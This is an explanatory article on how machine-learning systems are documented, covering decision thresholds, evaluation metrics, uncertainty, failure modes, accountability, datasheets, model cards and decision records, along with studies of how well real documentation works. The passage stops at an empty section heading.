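# Documenting design decisions, uncertainty and failure modes in deployed machine-learning systems

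## What the documentation of a machine-learning system records

The documentation of a machine-learning system consists of the records that show how its makers built it, why they built it that way, how far to trust its outputs and how it may fail. It includes standard templates, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models, as well as test reports, contracts, meeting minutes and system logs. Developers use these records to maintain the system. If it causes harm, regulators, courts and journalists may need them to find out what happened.

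There are many proposals for such records, but less evidence on how they work in practice. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed methods and found 21 papers with such evidence. The evidence was mixed on whether documentation brings its hoped-for benefits, such as informing users better and making developers think harder about harm. Winecoff and Bogen also distinguish documentation from transparency, because a company can document a system thoroughly without showing outsiders any of it, and a published summary can omit information in the internal files.

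### From data to a decision

In supervised learning, a common way to build these systems, developers start with examples whose answers they know, such as scans paired with confirmed diagnoses. They choose a family of candidate models and a loss function, which is a formula that puts a number on each error. A computer then searches the family for the model with the lowest average loss over the N examples:

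average loss = (1/N) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N)

Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights. The average loss on the training data only estimates the loss on unseen cases, so the resulting model is hypothetical and never provably correct (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

A trained model gives each new case a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. Someone must then choose the threshold, the cut-off that determines which scores lead to action. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. Patients at or above it have advanced surgery, while those below it have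 a more conservative operation.

The 10% threshold is a judgement about harm. Suppose advanced surgery brings a benefit B to a woman with a malignant tumour and does a harm H to a woman with a benign one. If p is the probability of malignancy, operating is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, so the threshold t satisfies t/(1 − t) = H/B. At 10% the ratio is 1 to 9, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX from 5%, which allows 19 needless operations per necessary one, to 40%, which allows three for every two. The model's weights are the same at each threshold, but the patients' treatment is very different. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the threshold with a statistical formula, because the usual formula treats catching positives and sparing negatives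 as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

### What code and weights leave out

A programmer who read the software of a hospital using such a model would find at most the number 0.10. The nine-to-one judgement behind it would be in somebody's notes, if anyone had written it down. The model's weights also don't record the reasons behind them. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on pneumonia patients had linked asthma with a lower risk of death. The link existed in the data because people with asthma tended to reach hospital sooner, and doctors there treated them faster because they considered them high-risk. Inspecting the model can reveal the link, but explaining it requires knowing how the hospital treated those patients.

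Published code may not be enough to establish what a system does. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the roughly 615,000 lines of recommender code that the social network X had voluntarily released, working backwards from the timeline that a user sees. They found 13 points where the live system depends on a model, service, label list or setting that is missing from the release. For example, the factor that lowers the rank of posts from accounts the user does not follow defaults to 0.75 in the code, but the production system may override that value. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder after X built its language model Grok into them. The release also still contains code from 2023 that the 2025 system never reaches, which a careless reader could analyse by mistake.

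Source code explains less of a system's behaviour when AI agents write and run the software. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), behaviour in these systems also depends on the model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tools and environment, all of which can change while the source code stays the same.

The missing material has to come from people, and from stages well before and after training. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, divide the life of a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what to record at each stage. The records from commissioning should include the purpose of the system, the case for having it, any impact assessment and the contracts with suppliers. They suspect that much of this goes unrecorded because it does not occur to the people in charge that anyone will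 need it, which they call "unwitting opacity".

### Five basic measures

Test results make up much of what developers do write down. In a hypothetical test, a system screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 are truly positive. It flags 100 cases, including 40 of the 50 positives.

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | How common positive cases are among everything the system sees | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
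| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of truly positive cases that the system flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | At 0.9, the positive case scores higher in 90 of 100 such pairs |
| Calibration | Among cases given confidence p, a share p are correct | Of 200 cases given a 30% chance of being positive, 60 are positive |

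Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the invented system is used in a place where only 5 cases in 1,000 are positive, and it still catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 6.3% of negatives, it will flag 4 true cases and about 63 false ones per 1,000. Its precision drops from 40% to 6%, even though the model has not changed. Without the base rate, a buyer can learn very little from a precision figure about what to expect.

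AUC does not depend on a chosen threshold because it measures only how well the model ranks cases. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Experts disagree about using it when positives are rare. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for developers, recommends AUC for comparing two models as long as the dataset is roughly balanced. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading on unbalanced data, but they add that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful. A hospital cannot work out from AUC alone how many false alarms its nurses will get.

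AUC also does not measure calibration. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every patient would fall below the 10% threshold. Conversely, in the study that Van Calster and colleagues use, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour. A model that gave all 894 a 49% chance of malignancy would be well calibrated on average but could not distinguish the women with malignant tumours from the rest.

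### Three things that people call uncertainty

A score of 50% does not by itself show whether the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from noise in the world, or *epistemic*, meaning it comes from lack of data or knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas the result of the flip cannot be known in advance. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a poor guess from little data.

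What a person acting on a score can usefully do about its uncertainty depends on whether the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from noise. If the cause is lack of knowledge, it may help to order another test, collect more data or hand the case to a human. If it is noise, more examples of the same sort will not help. The boundary between the two depends on the system's design. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate completely once the developer adds another, so apparent noise may result from the choice of inputs. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that physicists and machine-learning researchers also differ over what the word "model" means, and so over what exactly is uncertain.

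Uncertainty about a test result is separate from uncertainty about an individual prediction. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 for ADNEX, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. They computed the interval by resampling the 894 patients 1,000 times and recalculating the AUC each time. The interval indicates how much the AUC might have differed with another sample of similar women. It does not measure the uncertainty in one woman's diagnosis or cover a hospital whose patients differ from those in the study. A document can therefore report a narrow interval around a high overall AUC even when a particular patient's score is based on almost no comparable cases.

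### Failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way a system or component can fail, stated with its cause and effect. For example, the pneumonia model rates people with asthma as low-risk because its training data reflect the extra care they received, so a hospital that used the scores to decide admissions could send these patients home. A team can test for this failure, make someone responsible for it, and check later whether it occurred. A statement such as "the model may be inaccurate" is too general to count as a failure mode. Engineers have formal methods for finding failure modes before an accident.

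Many failure modes lie outside the model. Cobbe and colleagues observe that problems often start with what an organisation uses a system for, or with bad assumptions about its use. For example, a well-calibrated alert still fails if it goes off so often that staff ignore it.

### Accountability to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is merely providing information. His later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*,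 distinguishes accountability as a virtue, for which people praise an official, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call the official to account. Documentation is mainly relevant to accountability as a mechanism.

On this definition, publishing a document does not make anyone accountable, because no forum has to examine it. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a group of citizens, and each applies its own standards. Two papers from 2022 adapt the scheme to algorithms. *A relationship and not a thing* adds the public as a third party beside the developer and the regulator. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that people harmed by blameworthy actions almost always belong in the forum, with the power to demand an explanation.

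Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Some of them leave before anyone notices that their decisions worked badly. Machine learning adds more contributors. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 practitioners recruited online. In-house staff had helped design the systems in 65% of cases, contractors or consultants in 41%, and firms hired to build a custom system in 32%, with some cases involving more than one of these groups. Unless decisions are recorded with names and dates, a forum may not know whom to question.

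### When a record was made, and who reads it

A record written before a decision takes effect can preserve people's actual reasons for it and the options they rejected. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) recounts that US courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied afterwards as suspect "post hoc rationalization". However, an early record describes a plan, and the running system may differ from it.

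Automatic logs record the input, the model version, the score, the action and the time, but seldom why the system acted as it did. Even a record that the law requires for each decision can lack the reason. Brandes examined a small sample of 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to give their reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule.

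After harm occurs, investigators reconstruct events from logs, files and interviews. They can ask questions that nobody thought of earlier, but they depend on the records that survive and on witnesses who may have something to lose. Brandes argues that even when a reconstruction is accurate, a reader cannot tell it from an excuse.

People can also falsify records made at the time of the events. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 87% of organisations logged information automatically and 47% kept some records by hand. Almost a quarter of respondents had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit. Eleven per cent reported that someone outside the organisation had queried or contested its records.

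Four readers may come to these records with different needs:

- The builders need to know why a predecessor dropped a variable or chose a loss function, so that they do not undo a safeguard by accident.
- The deployer, such as a hospital or a city, needs the intended use, the population in the tests, the base rate and the reasoning behind the threshold.
- The person affected needs to know what the system's role was, which facts counted and how to object.
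- The investigator needs dated reasons, and logs that match each output to the version that produced it.

One document is unlikely to serve every reader. Winecoff and Bogen note that the technical reports on the language models GPT-4 and Llama 2, which can exceed 50 pages, are valuable to researchers but may be inaccessible to people without technical training. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much detail can hide information, intentionally or not.

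Four questions make it possible to compare one system's records with another's:

- Which decisions can a reader trace to a person, a date and a reason?
- Which of the uncertainties that the builders knew about reach the user who acts on the output?
- Which failures did the builders foresee in writing, and did those failures or others occur?
- Who used the records afterwards, and did anyone have to answer for what they contained?

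## Datasheets and model cards, as proposed and as filled in

In 2018 two research groups, both including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, proposed templates that many developers have since adopted or adapted. A datasheet is a set of questions and answers about a dataset. A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. The datasheets and model cards that developers publish are usually much less detailed than those proposed.

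### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors differ in various ways from the ideal one an engineer can assume in calculations, and whether a difference matters depends on the circuit. Similarly, a gap in a dataset may be harmless in one application but ruin another.

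The comparison with electronics datasheets is weaker on trust. International standards specify how to test electronic components, and the International Electrotechnical Commission counts close to 20,000 experts who help write them. Machine learning had no equivalent standards for datasets in 2018. Gebru and colleagues also make clear that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, so a reader has to trust whoever filled it in.

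The questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. To try them out, the researchers filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that a team based mostly at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007.

| Group | Typical question | Answer for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | What is the dataset for? | Testing whether software can tell if two photos show the same person, when nobody has controlled the pose or lighting |
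| Composition | What does it contain, and which groups of people? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people; 77.5% male, 83.5% White, 1.57% aged 20 or under |
| Collection | Where did the data come from, and did people consent? | Online news articles; no consent, because the pictures were already public |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators do to the raw data? | Software found the faces, a person removed its mistakes, and the names came from captions |
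| Uses | Which tasks are unsuitable? | High-stakes tasks such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | How can others get it, and on what terms? | Free download; no licence, but a request to cite the original paper |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how do users learn of errors? | The University of Massachusetts, through a mailing list and a public list of errors |

Some of the answers are specific enough to help a developer foresee a failure. For example, the creators found faces with an older program, the Viola-Jones detector, which may make systematic errors by race, gender or age. It also tends to miss faces in profile, so the dataset has few side views. A face-recognition model could score well on this dataset and still do badly on photos taken from the side.

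Other answers are "Unknown". The researchers could not establish whether anyone had carried out an ethical review, told the people in the photographs about the dataset or assessed its possible effects on them. They had not made the dataset, and were reconstructing its history a decade later from published papers and its website. The figures by age, gender and race come from a 2014 study in which paid crowd workers labeled the images, so the dataset's first users did not have them. The researchers advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and to answer each group of questions at the stage it covers.

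The example's summary table gives the number of people as 5,649, but the 1,680 people with several images and the 4,069 with one add up to 5,749. The datasheet also rates the risk of harm as minimal because the photographs were already public, which is a weak argument and fits badly with the warning against use in law enforcement.

A second example datasheet, for film reviews collected by the computer scientists Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, contains more of the reasoning behind the data. Pang and Lee labelled a review positive if it gave at least four stars out of five and negative if it gave at most two, and they discarded those in between. A developer can work out from this that a model trained on the data was given no lukewarm reviews. Pang and Lee also kept at most 20 reviews per author for each label, to include enough different authors.

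The researchers revised the questions over about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped under one heading, so the researchers spread them across the other groups. They also reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the researchers replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts. A company therefore doesn't have to judge its own compliance, which probably makes it more willing to answer, but anyone who later uses the datasheet in an investigation has to draw the legal conclusion themselves.

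### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, applied the same approach to trained models. Its template has nine sections. One of its two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What it covers | Card for the smile detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a neural network |
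| Intended use | Purposes, users and unsuitable uses | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Results by age and gender; race, skin type, camera and lighting may matter too |
| Metrics | Measures, thresholds and uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
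| Evaluation data | Test data, and the reason for choosing them | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos, as a basic proof of concept |
| Training data | The same details where possible | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Charts of the error rates by group |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms and mitigations | The faces belong to public figures |
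| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No results by race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

The template's main innovation is to ask developers to break down test results by group and by combinations of groups. Developers had mostly reported a single figure for the whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues take the idea of combining groups from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about Emma DeGraffenreid's failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges observed that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

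A model's average error rates can hide differences between subgroups. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and its error rates are 2%, 10%, 10% and 2%, respectively. Results broken down only by gender or only by age would show a 6% error rate for every group, even though the rate for older men and younger women is five times that for the others.

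Dividing the test data also makes each result less certain, because each group is smaller. For an error rate p measured on n cases, a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. If the error rate is 10%, the margin is about 2 percentage points for a group of 1,000 and about 8 for a group of 50. An apparent gap between two small groups may therefore be due to chance. The template calls for confidence intervals where possible, and an explanation of how the developers calculated them.

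For a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommend four error rates. In the hypothetical test from the previous section, a system flagged 100 of 1,000 cases and caught 40 of the 50 true positives. Its error rates would be:

- False positive rate: 60 of the 950 true negatives, or 6.3%.
- False negative rate: 10 of the 50 true positives, or 20%.
- False discovery rate: 60 of the 100 flagged cases, or 60%.
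- False omission rate: 10 of the 900 unflagged cases, or 1.1%.

Different groups may care most about different rates. In the paper's example of a surveillance system, the people who run it may worry most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false alarms. Developers should therefore list all four rates, explain which they prioritized and why, and state the threshold and the reason for it. Ideally, a digital card would have a slider that lets readers see the results at other thresholds.

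The smile detector's card follows only part of this advice. The closest it comes to a reason for the threshold of 0.5 is a remark that all four error rates at that threshold lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The remark does not weigh the harm of one error against another, as the doctors did with the ovarian tumour model. The charts show a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, which means that when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is more often wrong. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate. The researchers conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse audience, but they say so in the paper's text and not on the card, where a user would look.

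Their other example covers a classifier that Jigsaw, a technology unit in the Google group, built in 2017 to estimate how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. The card recommends using it to help human moderators and warns against fully automated moderation. To test it, the researchers inserted words for different identities into toxic and harmless template sentences, then used a variant of AUC to measure how well the model separated the two kinds for each word. Version 1 did badly on sentences with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". After Jigsaw had worked on the bias, version 5 gave much more even results. Because results can change this much between versions, each new version needs a new card.

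The toxicity card discloses that the artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments and that the training data are proprietary. The card also gives no threshold, so a newspaper could not use it to work out how many harmless comments the model would flag.

### Reasons, uncertainty and failure in the two templates

Both templates have room for some design rationale. A datasheet should explain why the creators made the dataset, why they split it as they did for training and testing, and why a sample is unrepresentative. A model card should explain the choice of threshold, test data and performance measures. Almost the only question in either template that touches on rejected options is why the developers chose these measures over others. Neither template has a place for the other datasets or types of model that a team tried, or for who made each decision and when. Engineers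 use a separate document, the decision record, for that information.

On uncertainty, datasheets cover errors and noise in the data, and model cards cover the precision of test results. Neither template covers the uncertainty of an individual prediction, which a doctor or moderator faces.

Model cards cover failure under unsuitable uses, risks and caveats. Developers should identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. If they cannot tell, they should write down that they considered the question. This is fairly close to a list of failure modes, although the template does not call for the cause of each failure or a test that would detect it. A template also cannot supply knowledge that its users lack, such as why asthma patients in the pneumonia data had a low death rate.

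Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the quality of a model card depends on its author's integrity. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using model cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

Other templates appeared at about the same time. FactSheets, from researchers at IBM, describe a whole AI service, including whether its datasets have datasheets. Data statements, by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman, describe language datasets and can include the native language and social background of the people who labelled the data. Google's Data Cards began as a lighter form of datasheet, which the company released with its Open Images dataset.

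### What developers write on model cards

Most evidence on real model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site labels every model's introductory text file "Model Card", whether or not the file follows the template. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 of these cards with 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies and 30 GitHub documents that did not claim to be model cards. It checked each document against 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the original proposal.

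For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. 32% mentioned uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements to support what they wrote. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the GitHub documents without the label. Company cards and voluntary cards on GitHub contained more. The researchers checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct.

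They also found cards at both extremes of detail. In its ethics section, one company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, and mentioned no other source of bias. By contrast, the chip maker Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, lists conditions under which the model may fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden and dark scenes. A buyer can check whether the cameras in a particular building produce such images.

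In 2024 Liang and colleagues published a much larger analysis, of 32,111 model cards. They found notable gaps in the descriptions of limitations and evaluation, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper about general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download and adapt.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models of this kind on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found that 498 (99.6%) had a card of some form, though that figure partly reflects how the website labels its pages. Among the 500 models, 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety, 425 (85%) had a stated licence, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model.

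The researchers then searched the cards for words connected with categories of risk in a US government framework. Information security came up in 288 cards, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and harmful bias in 183. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words its card used. Differences between developers were clearer. Meta and Google used more of these words, and the Chinese company Alibaba used fewer in the cards for its Qwen models. Bhat and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between the most popular Hugging Face models and less popular ones. User demand seems to do little to improve documentation, and a developer's own habits seem to matter more.

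Counting words is a crude measure of a card's depth, since a vague warning can contain the same words as a detailed test report. Chae and colleagues report that many developers fill safety sections with such warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content, without stating what they tested or which failures they saw. They also found that developers seldom explain in any standard way how other models influenced theirs. A model trained on an older model's text or judgements can inherit its habits, and users cannot tell where these came from.

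The study also bears on who is responsible for misuse. A card may warn against certain uses, but 61.4% of the models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences grant such broad rights that developers have hardly any legal room to restrict use. Alibaba, for instance, publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards do not mention it, and most Qwen models carry the Apache licence. If a user ignores a card's warning and an accident follows, the developer may therefore have no legal claim against that user.

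*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) collected 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates and earlier research on model cards. The original model card template covered 20 of them. The study also examined ten published cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were popular at the time. The praised cards together covered 13 of the requirements, and the popular models' cards covered 11.

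All ten cards described the training or test results in some way. None explained how the model's predictions could be made understandable to the people they affect, and only one reported an outside audit. None discussed trade-offs between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness, although several of the guidelines call for this. FactSheets include trade-offs and the model card template does not, which partly explains the omission. Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages, but the praised cards were not much fuller than the others.

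Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, analysed 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings, which makes it hard to compare models or notice missing information. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test results. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias or unsuitable uses, often superficially.

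The 60% for unsuitable uses is nearly double the 32% that Bhat and colleagues reported three years earlier. Cards may have improved, but the two studies used different samples and counting rules, so the figures don't establish that they did. In both studies, developers wrote more about what a model is and how well it scores than about how it may fail.

### Whether the documents change what engineers do

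A datasheet or model card that few outsiders read could still be useful if it made engineers think harder. Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), examined this possibility by studying how engineers select and prepare training data. It focused on "ethical sensitivity", the tendency to notice, analyse and act on the aspects of one's work that affect society. In a related 2021 article, Boyd reported that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. This supports the case for datasheets, but an engineer may still recognise a problem and use the data anyway, for example because no other data are available.

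Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, a tool for writing model cards. It adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one and links to good examples. DocML also connects sections of the card to the code they describe and warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

Sixteen people with experience building and sharing models took part. The researchers randomly assigned eight to use the tool and eight to work without it. All had just read about the model card proposal. Each participant received code with an incomplete card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks: choosing between two models and completing the documentation, then building a new model and updating the card. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code without telling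 the participants.

Three of the eight people given DocML wrote about ethics, mostly about the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. This is weak evidence that the tool made a difference. If it had no effect and three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three were in the DocML group. One of the three also couldn't use the tool until the end of the second task because of a technical fault.

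The tool did not help people find mistakes. Those who had it corrected nine of a possible 24 contradictions, compared with ten for those without it. The tool did make it easier to find the relevant code and to keep the card consistent with the notes beside it, which helps whoever maintains the model. However, a 40-minute exercise cannot show whether the card would stay accurate over a year of changes.

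Critics of compulsory disclosure point to privacy notices and nutrition labels, which often fail to inform the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that this objection is weaker for model cards because their readers are technically capable. But the 16 participants in the DocML experiment were also technically capable, had the code in front of them and were invited to improve the card, and together they corrected only 19 of 48 contradictions. Someone who downloads a model and skims its card is unlikely to do better. Neither experiment measured whether cards led the people who deploy models to make better decisions, which is the main benefit claimed in the proposals.

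### Cards written by software

If people write poor cards, software might write better ones. Documentation takes time, and companies in a hurry to release a product tend to neglect it. Mamirov and colleagues also observe that major changes to a model rarely lead to changes in its documentation. A program could fill in the version number, training settings and error rates every time a team trained a new model, and would make fewer copying mistakes. Liu and colleagues have shown that language models can draft an entire card from a paper and its code.

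Language models can also check cards cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for a model's public documents. Three language models then rate the coverage of each topic as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority rating is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Several leading companies scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, which assign 45% to safety evaluation and critical risks. They measure how much a developer has disclosed, not whether it is true, so a safe model with poor documentation would score badly.

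Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets from the start. They think much of a datasheet's value comes from making the creators reflect while they can still change the dataset, and that this is lost if a program fills in the answers. Bhat and colleagues add that generated text inevitably introduces errors and biases. They also searched GitHub for projects using Google's Model Card Toolkit, a 2020 tool that fills in statistics from a developer's code, and found only one. They suspect that the toolkit did little to help with the sections developers find hardest, on intentions, concerns and ethics.

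Separating facts from reasons resolves much of the disagreement. Error rates by group, confidence intervals and dataset sizes exist in files, and software can copy or calculate them more reliably than a tired engineer. The reason for a threshold may exist only in someone's memory. A language model that has to fill in the reason without notes from the team can produce a plausible one, but nobody had that reason when the team chose the threshold. It would mislead a court or auditor who relied on it, just as an excuse that an official thought up afterwards would.

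Supporters of automation can fairly answer that most handwritten cards show little deliberation either. But readers can see from an empty section that nobody answered the question, just as the "Unknown" entries for Labeled Faces in the Wild show where the record stops. Generated text would hide these gaps, and a scoring system based on detailed coverage could reward this. It would be safer to let software fill in the measurements, mark any text it drafts, and leave a section on reasons blank until a named person writes it.

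## Records of decisions kept while a model is built

Datasheets and model cards have little room for rejected options, so a team that wants to record the reasons for its decisions needs other methods, some of which are decades older than machine-learning documentation.

### From Rittel's issues to decision records

In 1970 the design theorist Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz proposed the issue-based information system for groups working on problems such as town planning, where people often disagree about what the problem is. The group writes down each issue as a question, along with the possible answers, called positions, and the arguments for and against each one. A team building an alert system might ask which score should trigger an alert, with 0.1 and 0.5 as positions. One argument against 0.1 would be that it produces more alerts than staff could respond to. Rejected positions stay on record,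 so a later reader can check whether the arguments against them still hold. However, the record grows with the debate, and somebody has to maintain it.

The programmer Michael Nygard proposed a much shorter format for software, the architecture decision record, in a 2011 blog post. Each record is a text file of a page or two, stored with the code. It describes the context of a decision, the decision itself, its status (such as proposed or accepted) and its consequences, including the bad ones. If the team later changes its mind, it writes a new record and keeps the old one, marked as superseded. Nygard wanted to help newcomers who, without knowing the reasons for a puzzling choice, can only accept or change it blindly. The original format has no heading for rejected alternatives, but many later versions add one.

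### Eight questions about a model

*Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) divides the choices behind a machine-learning model into eight groups, each with a question to answer in writing. Its example is an imaginary system for recognising objects in photographs, modelled on AlexNet, a neural network from 2012.

| Choice | Question | Answer in the example | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
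| Objective | What is the model meant to achieve? | Sort social media photos by the objects in them | To help ordinary users |
| Training data | What are good examples of the desired behaviour? | ImageNet, a set of millions of labelled pictures | They should resemble the pictures the model will meet |
| Representation | Which features are relevant? | 256 × 256 pixels in three colours | This keeps the position of each pixel |
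| Model type | Which patterns should the model use? | A network that looks for patterns in neighbouring pixels | Such patterns define shapes and textures |
| Optimisation objective | How do competing models compare? | By correct labels on the training data, with a penalty for large weights | The penalty discourages memorising |
| Learning algorithm | How does the search work? | Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps | It worked on similar networks |
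| Output | How should the output appear? | The single most likely label | Users need one label per picture |
| Evaluation | How well does the model work in actual use? | How often the right label comes first, or in the top five | To see whether showing several labels would help |

Enni and Assent compare the answers to preregistration, in which scientists publish the plan of an experiment before running it. A team that has written down what it expects can later find out which expectation was wrong. For example, researchers had assumed that networks of this type, trained on ImageNet, recognise objects by building up increasingly complex shapes, but later experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture. Written expectations also help with debugging, because if the code does what the record describes and the model still fails, the fault is in the design.

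One weakness of the comparison with preregistration is that developers revise their answers as they test each version of the model. Unless they keep the earlier answers with their dates, nobody can tell a prediction from a description written after the result. The eight questions also don't cover who made each choice. Although Enni and Assent advise developers to consider how bad each kind of error is, they treat all wrong labels alike in their example.

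### Five documents about a dataset

A dataset may outlive the first model trained on it by many years. Researchers built ImageNet in the late 2000s, and some of its problems did not come to light until 2019. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, propose five documents, modelled on those that software engineers write at each stage of a project:

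- A requirements specification explains why anyone needs the data, which uses to avoid, whom the team consulted and how it settled conflicts between them.
- A design document explains how the team will meet the requirements, and why existing datasets are unsuitable.
- An implementation diary records the reasons for choices made during collection and labelling, and anything unexpected.
- A testing report compares the data with the requirements, and lists the requirements that nobody tested, with reasons.
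- A maintenance plan covers how to find and correct errors and out-of-date data.

Each document has an owner, and the requirements template ends with a grid for names, roles and dates. Writing the requirements first matters because teams like to start collecting data at once, or to adjust the requirements to fit a dataset they already have. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that a team could use its task-tracking software as the diary and block each decision until someone has recorded a justification. They supply templates for the requirements, design and testing documents, but not for the diary, which is probably the hardest of the five documents to maintain.

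They did not test whether the documents improve datasets, and they call for more research on the costs and benefits. There is some evidence that published documents often leave out owners. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried to convert 20 model cards and datasheets into formal requirements. Although they had looked for good examples, information such as who had originated a requirement was missing so often that they dropped the field.

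### Two records of real training runs

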